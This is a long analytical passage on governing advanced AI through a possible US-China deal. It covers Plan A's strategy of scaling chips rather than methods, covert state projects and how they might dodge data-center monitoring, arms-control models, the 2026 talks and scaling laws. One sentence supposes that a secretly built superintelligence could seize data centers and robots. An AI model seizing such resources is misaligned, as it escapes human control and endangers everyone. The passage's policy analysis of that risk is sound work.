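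For this reason, Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a more dangerous successor, even if it could do little harm itself. Governments would have to prevent its training, because they could not verify afterwards that every copy had been deleted. Barnett also expects such models to be especially tempting to build, because automating research looks less dangerous than building a system that could directly cause a disaster.

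## Letting AI advance by added computing power, not new methods

Governments could also let AI keep improving and try to control where the improvement comes from. *AI 2040* proposes this under the name Plan A. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, released it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and steer companies toward larger training runs and away from new methods. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than without the deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead restrict both large training runs and research.

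Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the plan, describes the first steps. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides can audit. Companies would keep training models there, under a capability limit that the governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe. According to Forethought, training runs under the plan would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035.

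### Why chips and not methods

A covert project can copy a published method on the day it appears, but it has to obtain its own chips. Suppose a monitored project starts with 30 times as much compute as a covert one, and the monitored project's effective compute, which counts better methods as well as chips, then grows 1,000-fold. The table sets the covert project's starting level to 1.

| | Monitored project | Covert project | Monitored project's lead |
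|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 1 | 30× |
| After a 1,000-fold gain from chips | 30,000 | 1 | 30,000× |
| After a 1,000-fold gain from published methods | 30,000 | 1,000 | 30× |

If the gain comes from chips, the covert project gets none of it and still cannot train what the monitored project could train at the start. Published methods would instead give the covert project the whole gain, taking it to 33 times that starting point. The monitored project would still be 30 times ahead, but the covert project might by then be able to build something dangerous.

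Many methods fall between these extremes. If gains depend on scale as Gundlach and colleagues measured, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would get roughly 30 percent of the saving, or about 300-fold in the example. Where the plan needs new methods at all, it would favor ones with gains of this kind. It also lists large libraries of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which are expensive to build, and software designed together with particular hardware, which runs badly on other chips. New architectures and better ways to adjust a model's parameters spread most easily, because a short paper can describe them.

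### How much a state could hide

Three supplements give the details of the plan. *Covert AI Projects* estimates what a state could hide, *Verification Plan* covers monitoring of known sites, and *Capability Scaling Strategy* covers how capability should grow.

The AI Futures Project expects investigators to trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips already sold are in data centers too big to hide, and that the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead investigators to most of the others.

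The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The untraced 1.5 percent would be three million. *Covert AI Projects* estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China and the American investigators are competent. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for the chance of detection. The tracing figure is therefore at the pessimistic end of the range, and the scenario's covert project is nearer the optimistic end.

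This matters for how long the deal is safe. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, gives the team's best guess that, once AI systems are doing AI research, a tenfold cut in compute makes progress about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the rule holds for larger cuts, the slowdown from a cut of r is

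6^(log₁₀ r)

For r = 30 this is about 14, so work that would have taken a leading company one year would take the covert project 14. The ends of Larsen's interval give 6 and 22 years. If the factor of 30 refers to the 500,000-chip project, a project with 1.5 million chips would need about six years, and one with three million about three and a half. Astral Codex Ten reports that even a state using the whole untraced 1.5 percent would need more than a decade, which is hard to reconcile with this rough calculation. Larsen says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain.

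Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is more than the scenario's covert project has. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so less than half of the median estimate has been publicly documented. Inspectors under Plan A would have much better access than export officials do, including to Chinese data centers, where many smuggled chips may be. Still, the smuggling shows that it is quite possible to move half a million chips past a determined government.

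The covert project would also have trouble keeping its chips running. One reader of the plan understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a 14-year project would have to replace its whole stock at least twice. Ordinary computers would be a poor substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, too many to use in secret.

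### Why research would be public

The plan would make every method public, even though it also tries to keep methods from a covert project. It assumes that methods will leak anyway, because they are only information, and that it is better for everyone to know about them. Companies could still do research, but they would have to publish it, and the Consortium that runs the deal would decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Model parameters would remain secret, since anyone who obtained them could remove a model's safeguards.

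Publishing new methods would help with verification. Governments could see what their rivals were working on, so a company could not quietly gain a lead through a method unknown to inspectors. Governments could also test each new method and estimate how much compute a dangerous model would then require, which they cannot do while companies keep their best methods secret.

Requiring companies to share their discoveries should also reduce the amount of research. A company has less reason to pay for a discovery it must give to its competitors, and the AI Futures Project calls this "a feature, not a bug". Readers who commented on the plan had doubts, pointing out that the company that makes a discovery still gets to use it first, and that Google published the Transformer without being legally required to. Another reader thought companies might turn to research that only they could exploit because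 it depended on their own data or hardware. That would suit the plan fairly well, since such methods are also the least useful to a covert project.

Publication cannot be undone, however, so if the parties later decided that openness had been a mistake, they could keep only new research secret. Published techniques might also make existing open models more dangerous, and anyone can run those models on hardware the deal does not cover.

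### If someone publishes a far better method

The most serious objection to public research is that it might give everyone a method like the one Byrnes expects, which would need only a few chips. The reader who raised this objection wanted governments to restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances and punish anyone who spread it. Under this proposal, American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories to check that neither country was racing ahead.

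The AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks of AI and the evidence that a system is safe. It was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another participant objected to the proposal itself, because if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the efficient method and could each run it secretly. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad, and valued secrecy mainly for the delay.

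Neither arrangement lets inspectors verify anything once such a method exists. Keeping the method secret would deny it to thousands of smaller groups, which is a large benefit, but the two governments best able to run a covert project would still have it. The plan therefore relies on nobody finding the method before 2040.

### Whether governments could hold methods back

Ordinary improvements are a more certain problem. One reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its chatbot more pleasant to use. Academics begin to suspect that the technique also makes the model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it raises the matter with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. The reader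 doubted that regulators could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two.

Halving the pace of progress in methods would not be enough if Ho's estimate of 10× a year is right. Half that pace, on a logarithmic scale, is about 3.2× a year, or 100,000-fold over ten years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's figures that the world's stock of compute would grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. Methods would then contribute more than chips, and a covert project could copy most of those methods. If the present pace is only 3× a year, half of it gives about 240-fold over the decade, and chips would contribute most of the progress, which is the plan's aim.

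More compute could make new methods easier to find, because improvements that depend on scale are much easier to see in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought argues that larger runs would keep exposing such improvements, so it would be hard under Plan A to hold methods back while scaling up compute. A cap on training runs would make these improvements harder to find and reduce the need to restrict research.

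This objection seems right about discovery, but it damages the plan less than it seems to, because the improvements that large runs expose are mostly those that work best in large runs. A covert project could read about them and still get only part of the benefit.

### More chips and less warning

A large stock of chips would be dangerous if the deal failed. Tom Davidson, in a Forethought essay on "dry tinder", compares it to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with firewood. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute as in 2030. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself five times faster, so a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that broke the deal could also start using, all at once, every published method the Consortium had banned.

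A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that extra chips cannot speed up some steps. If an experiment takes a week, the next one has to wait a week. That makes the one-day figure hard to believe. Even so, a few weeks would be very little time for inspectors to find a violation and for governments to agree on a response.

To prevent this, the plan relies on a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China. Chinese data centers would be in Canada, with the roles reversed. If either side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centers.

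Davidson doubts that a country would destroy a cheating rival's data centers. It would expect to lose its own in return, so the fear of retaliation that holds countries back under nuclear deterrence would here discourage them from punishing a cheater. The cheater might already have copied its best model to a safe place. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Its leaders would need to be very sure of the evidence, and they might have only days to examine it.

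Davidson leans toward the reverse of Plan A, at least at first. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centers, and let AI advance slowly through better methods. This avoids building up a dangerous stock of chips, but methods leak to covert projects. Companies could reduce the leakage by improving security and favoring methods that need large scale or special hardware. Davidson's argument for starting this way is that governments could easily allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become valuable.

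One argument for allowing plenty of compute is safety. Developers with plenty of compute can get high performance from large models that reason in readable text, while those with less might need more efficient models whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought accepts that this is a considerable advantage for Plan A but is unsure which approach is safer overall. Larsen grants that a version limiting compute would address the problem and be "more enforceable than our version of Plan A".

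### Dismantling chip production

Some readers would go further and eliminate the chip industry. The two governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories and the lithography machines, and disperse the engineers who know how to build them. The reader who proposed this expected that if the deal later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. The plan would also simplify inspection, because a lithography plant is much easier to recognize than a forbidden idea.

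The AI Futures Project called the proposal "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried about covert projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would hardly matter in a world with billions of them, but if the rest had been destroyed, it could give its owner the most capable AI anywhere. After a decade of quietly improving its methods, the owner might be close to automating AI research, with nobody else able to respond.

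The reader answered that a covert project would have less to take over in such a world. Under Plan A, a secretly built superintelligence could seize huge data centers and millions of robots. Without them, it would have to build an industry where satellites could see it. The reader also put the chance that spies would discover the project above 70 percent. Neither side had a model that resolved the disagreement. Someone who had worked on the scenario preferred a milder course, in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips but let methods improve. That person thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

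### Watching the known data centers

Monitoring lawful sites becomes more demanding as compute grows. If compute grows 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, inspectors who account for 99.9 percent of chip time in 2040 could still miss an effort using ten times all the compute that existed in 2030. The covert chips considered in the scenario would be tiny by comparison.

The plan has several ways to let data centers run finished models while preventing secret training. One is to remove the fast links between racks of chips and limit the speed of the remaining ones. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would take more than a day to send one full update for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. But distributed training could get around much of this limit. The Covenant-72B team trained its model on about 20 separate groups of chips, compressing updates 146-fold and sending them every 30 steps.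 If 30 steps take five minutes, the same approach would slow training on the limited racks only about tenfold. Nobody has shown that it works with the thousands of groups a large data center would need.

Inspectors could also erase each rack's memory periodically, so a secret training run would lose its progress. In an early test, erasing one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. One suggested improvement is to keep storage drives outside the racks, which would leave much less to erase.

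A third method records the data going in and out of the racks and repeats a random sample of the work on a separate computer. That computer might leak the owner's secrets if the inspectors build it, but if the owner builds it, the inspectors can't be sure what program it is running. Public research eases this problem because the owner has fewer methods to hide, though customers' conversations would still need protection. Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation was correct without revealing it, but in one small experiment, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the computation. That might be tolerable if inspectors asked for very few proofs.

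Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to be ready after one or two years of work. The engineering company Amodo is building an early version of the recording and repeating system. The pilot runs on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

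## The case that a known route makes agreement harder

Governments could have excellent monitoring and still refuse to sign a treaty. When the route to advanced AI is well known, inspectors know what to look for, but every government also knows what to build. If training a dangerous model takes 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, officials can estimate what a secret program would cost and how soon it would produce results. Anyone who counts chips can also see which country is ahead, and that country may not want to stop.

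### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which knowledge of this kind makes a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weak team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

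A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another number, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Each team picks the level of safety that is best for itself, given what the others do.

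If none of the n teams knows any capability, even its own, they all choose the same level of safety. The chance of disaster is then

1 − µ/(en)

and falls to zero once µ reaches en. If every team knows every capability, the leader watches only the team in second place. It sets its safety at its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead means few precautions. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

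| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance, in which a team does not know even its own capability, is always safest. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. A known route ends that ignorance. If inspectors then count chips, they reveal each side's capability to the other, which corresponds to moving from the fourth column of the table to the fifth. This adds danger in the second row, but in the third row it reduces the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 percent.

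A known route might also make the race safer by raising µ. If success depends mostly on chips, a team gains little by skipping precautions. With two teams, full enmity and both teams' capabilities public, raising µ from 2 to 4 cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 percent. But a known route could also attract more competitors, and with µ at 2, having five teams instead of two would raise the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent.

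The teams in this model choose their precautions once and cannot sign an agreement, so the model describes what happens without one. A more dangerous race gives governments more reason to want an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need. Their result is a better argument that a known route makes racing dangerous than that it makes agreement harder.

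### How closely inspectors have to look

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) makes a more direct argument. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a limit that leaves both better off. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they rarely do, because a state can prove compliance by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying.

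In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out what the secret program costs, the first state will keep the deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG

Here λ is the chance that the program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains from success, and S is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if someone detects the program before it succeeds, or if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes public.

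Suppose that G is five times S. If a secret program has a 10 percent chance of success in each period (λ), the other side needs a 44 percent chance of detecting it. At 15 percent it needs a 71 percent chance, and at 20 percent detection has to be certain. A known route probably raises λ, because the cheater has to build something but not discover anything. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons, where a technically skilled state needs closer monitoring.

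A known route also raises τ, partly without any cooperation, because satellites can spot a big data center even if its owner admits no visitors. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons because ships are large and look different from civilian goods. Big data centers are also large, but they don't look different from civilian facilities.

If outside observation is not enough, the state has to open itself to inspection. The deal then also requires that inspectors not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. No deal is possible when deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programs, because it feared the United States would use what the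 inspectors learned to overthrow the regime.

The problem is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, because inspectors have to look more closely. It is also worse when the same site holds other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making it into weapons. The plants that produce the material are large, few and slow, but the weapons work could take place at many military bases and pass for tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to see far more of a country's armed forces.

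### Data centers that serve companies and armed forces

Checking AI involves both kinds of inspection. Counting the chips in a data center is like visiting a production plant, and shows little beyond how much computing power a country has. Finding out what the chips are doing is more like looking for weapons work. One building might run a company's customer service alongside an army's intelligence analysis. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists targeting recommendations and command and control among the other military uses of AI.

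Inspectors looking for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a site with a million H100s would have to check military jobs that took up more than 3 percent of the chip time. Even without reading the data, they might notice that an intelligence agency's use had tripled in a week, information that could be valuable to a rival.

The armed forces could move their work to separate sites that inspectors never enter, but a site with 29,000 H100s could complete the forbidden run in 100 days. The parties could let inspectors count the chips at exempt sites and keep the total well below that number, which might work for a high threshold. But with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft agreement, 290 H100s would be enough to break the rule in the same time, and few modern armed forces would accept an allowance smaller than that.

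Separating the two kinds of work would not remove the economic cost of a limit. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to lose the civilian ones. Missiles that a treaty forbids have little other use, whereas a forbidden AI model might also have designed drugs or run factories.

Inspection would probably expose more military secrets in China than in the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect it to carry fewer risks for a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites than for a secretive state whose military has a larger role. Friedman similarly thinks China is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military-linked work. But inspection could also expose American companies' valuable methods, which their government may see as part of its lead.

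The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A's monitoring would also compromise ordinary users' privacy, because governments would have physical access to readable text from nearly all AI use. The plan reserves 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that keep no record of conversations, compared with up to 100 billion for services without this protection. The essay argues that probably nothing would stop a government from dropping the protection later. That risk could turn voters against a treaty that both governments wanted.

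### Who keeps the lead

Even inspections that revealed no secrets could not settle what the treaty should allow. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* discusses a trade-off that the economist Thomas Schelling identified between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best position. Both sides have to be open to a deal in principle before enforcement matters.

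Friedman applies this to Plan A, which would give China access to new methods, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the front. These terms might attract Beijing, but they are also the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back. Friedman notes that Plan A's individual authors give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. In their analysis, the agreement would have about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

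Coe and Vaynman's model suggests a more hopeful answer. In the model, if inspection reveals no military secrets, two states can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because they can divide what they save by avoiding an arms race. But the model assumes that arming is only an expense and that the states can divide what they are disputing in any proportion. Advanced AI might earn its owner more than the race costs, and a technological lead is hard to divide, so Friedman is right that good verification is not enough. Even so, negotiators can change an unacceptable division of benefits, for instance by offering trade concessions.

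A known route sharpens the dispute over the lead, because both sides can estimate the lead from their chips. If the next advance might come from anywhere, the leading country would be less sure of staying ahead and would place more value on a limit for everyone as insurance. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in developing its own chips. An official who believes this has less reason to offer Beijing equal terms.

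One of Plan A's creators replied to *Is it Actually a Deal?* that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement. That seems right, but it also means that a clear lead gives the government that is ahead a reason to wait. The essay also doubts that Beijing expects to lose. It estimates the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, while China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. The creator conceded that if China caught up, or did not realize how much a few months could matter, the case for China joining would be much weaker. In that case, the United States might want an agreement more.

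Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" so that both countries agree to slow down. A known route makes such a threat more credible, because a country that depends on chips is vulnerable to losing access to them. But the threat also gives China a reason to build its own chip supply, and it weakens as China succeeds.

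A treaty would also need a way to settle later disputes. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way. Any procedure that suits one country may be unacceptable to the other, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. Plan A's creator answered that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited better proposals.

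The missing procedure matters more because Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centers. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but governments might have to judge an AI violation from the opinions of experts who disagree. Governments could also use the power to destroy data centers in a dispute unrelated to AI. A limit stated in chips or FLOP would be harder to dispute than a rule against dangerous methods, so a known route helps the negotiators on this point.

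### Ways to make agreement easier

Engineers can try to weaken the link between checking and spying. Shavit's fingerprints, sealed computers that repeat samples of work, and cryptographic proofs are all meant to confirm that a state is complying while revealing little else. If they worked, a state could accept much closer monitoring without becoming easier to attack. Amodo argues that such technology would let the United States and China slow AI development without trusting each other naively. These tools are the best reply to Coe and Vaynman's problem, though most are years from use.

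It is a weaker reply to Friedman, who calls "trustless" verification a mistake. Governments would still have to trust each side's initial declaration of its chip count, the monitoring hardware and the people who judge the evidence. Even a perfect meter would not settle why either state should stay in the agreement as the balance of power changes.

Friedman does support smaller steps, such as reciprocal notifications, managed access to declared civilian clusters and common tests for a few catastrophic capabilities. The United States could relax some export controls in return for Chinese cooperation. Friedman would begin with limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. These steps would expose fewer secrets and give inspectors some practice, but they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. They also fit the advice of Armstrong and colleagues, who recommend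 reducing enmity through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's May 2026 summit in Beijing. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that negotiators held the first AI dialogue during trade talks in September.

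Xi then made a state visit to Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents on 26 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) adds that they agreed to a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent gave more detail. The channel would let each country alert the other to serious incidents, and Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. However, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)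 reported that the channel's staffing and the response to an alert were not public.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had specifically agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

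The rivalry continued that week. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

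None of the two governments' public agreements so far includes verification. Lonergan made this point about the September measures, which are voluntary and would not restrain development or change the balance of AI power. The Shenzhen understanding has no published means of verification either. The incident channel depends on a government choosing to report its own accidents. The promise about military decisions would be hard to verify even with full access to data centers, because inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether a person approved an attack.

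These steps don't address who keeps the lead, which may be why the governments could agree on them quickly. They are weak evidence about whether either government would accept a limit on training, because none of them required giving up chips or letting in an inspector.

Researchers have gone further than the US and Chinese governments, though their work commits neither government to anything. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that can be checked, discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. The methods vary in maturity, and practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of officials and companies.

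## How predictable the route has been so far

The hope that inspectors can rely on counting chips and the fear of a race both assume that the route to advanced AI is known. Since 2020, developers have been able to forecast a model's error during training very accurately, but they have been much worse at forecasting what the model would be able to do. Since 2024, a growing share of what models can do has also come from computation that limits on training cover poorly or not at all.

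### The regular part

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that their error fell along simple curves, some of which held over a ten-million-fold range. When the team used compute as efficiently as it knew how, error fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of compute. Ten times the compute cut the error by about 11 percent, and halving the error took about a million times as much (2²⁰). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, but developers valued it because it was reliable.

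Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller formula to more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the average error in predicting the next token, and N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get below 1.69. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.99. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute, it gives 1.94. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

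Even this part of the record needed a correction. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Kaplan's team had set up all its runs as if they would be equally long, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Others have since replicated the equal split, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

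Training compute has grown fairly steadily. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows by only 2.5× a year, so training compute can keep growing at 5× a year only if runs last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips.

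Individual models have been harder to predict. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training.

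### Abilities that the curves did not predict

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a smooth fall in average error can hide sudden changes in particular skills, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than daily weather. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the version with 13 billion and 80 percent for the one with 175 billion. Some abilities also stay unknown until somebody asks for them. Players of a fantasy game built on GPT-3 found that they could get it to discuss almost anything. Dangerous skills could also appear suddenly or go unnoticed, which is one reason nobody can say in advance where a treaty's limit should be.

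A more recent surprise came in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version that September.

This would have been hard to forecast from the growth of compute, as a rough calculation shows. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training compute multiplied a model's odds of success on a broad knowledge test by about 2.2. At 5× a year, training compute grows about 6.5-fold in 14 months, which would have raised a score of 5 percent to 9 percent. Adding Ho's guess of 10× a year for better methods raises the predicted score to 20 percent. The relation comes from a different test and leaves out reasoning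 models, so it probably understates what training aimed at mathematics can do, but a forecaster in July 2025 had little better to use.

Several people have revised their forecasts for advanced AI, some to earlier dates and some to later ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, and progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, was "updating nearer and nearer", according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil still gave 2040 as a median date for full automation in a debate Patel published in November. The *AI 2027* forecasters had earlier moved their dates later.

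Forecasts of a slowdown have done poorly so far. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggested that progress might soon slow because companies could not keep expanding a technique called reinforcement learning at the same rate. But Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

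### What changed in 2024

Until 2024, most of a language model's ability came from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. The problems are usually ones whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or coding tasks. OpenAI's o1 learned this way to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Users could then get better answers by paying for longer reasoning.

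In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare spending compute on reinforcement learning with spending it on inference. Each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, scores rise by a roughly constant amount, but that amount is half as large for reinforcement learning. Matching the gain from k times as much inference therefore takes k² times as much reinforcement learning, so a gain that takes 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

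Companies could afford such increases because they started from very little. Ord puts reinforcement learning at about 1 percent of the training cost of the first reasoning models. By mid-2025, xAI had reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would make the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded that most further gains from reasoning would have to come from longer answers, which would raise the cost of each use.

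Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, that it has probably become much more efficient since o1, and that the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly. The steady rise of Epoch's index slightly supports that reply, although the index does not separate gains due to training from those due to longer reasoning.

### What a limit on training compute misses

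A compute threshold counts reinforcement learning as training, but a small amount can make a large difference to performance. Suppose someone takes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 1 percent, or 10²² FLOP, of reinforcement learning. By the earlier estimate, 16 H100s could do this in 18 days, or somewhat longer in practice, because chips usually run well below their top speed when generating text. The total would rise only to 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But on some tests, reasoning brings a gain equivalent to ten times the training compute, so the model might perform on them like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's draft agreement would allow 10²³ FLOP of further training, ten times the amount in this example.

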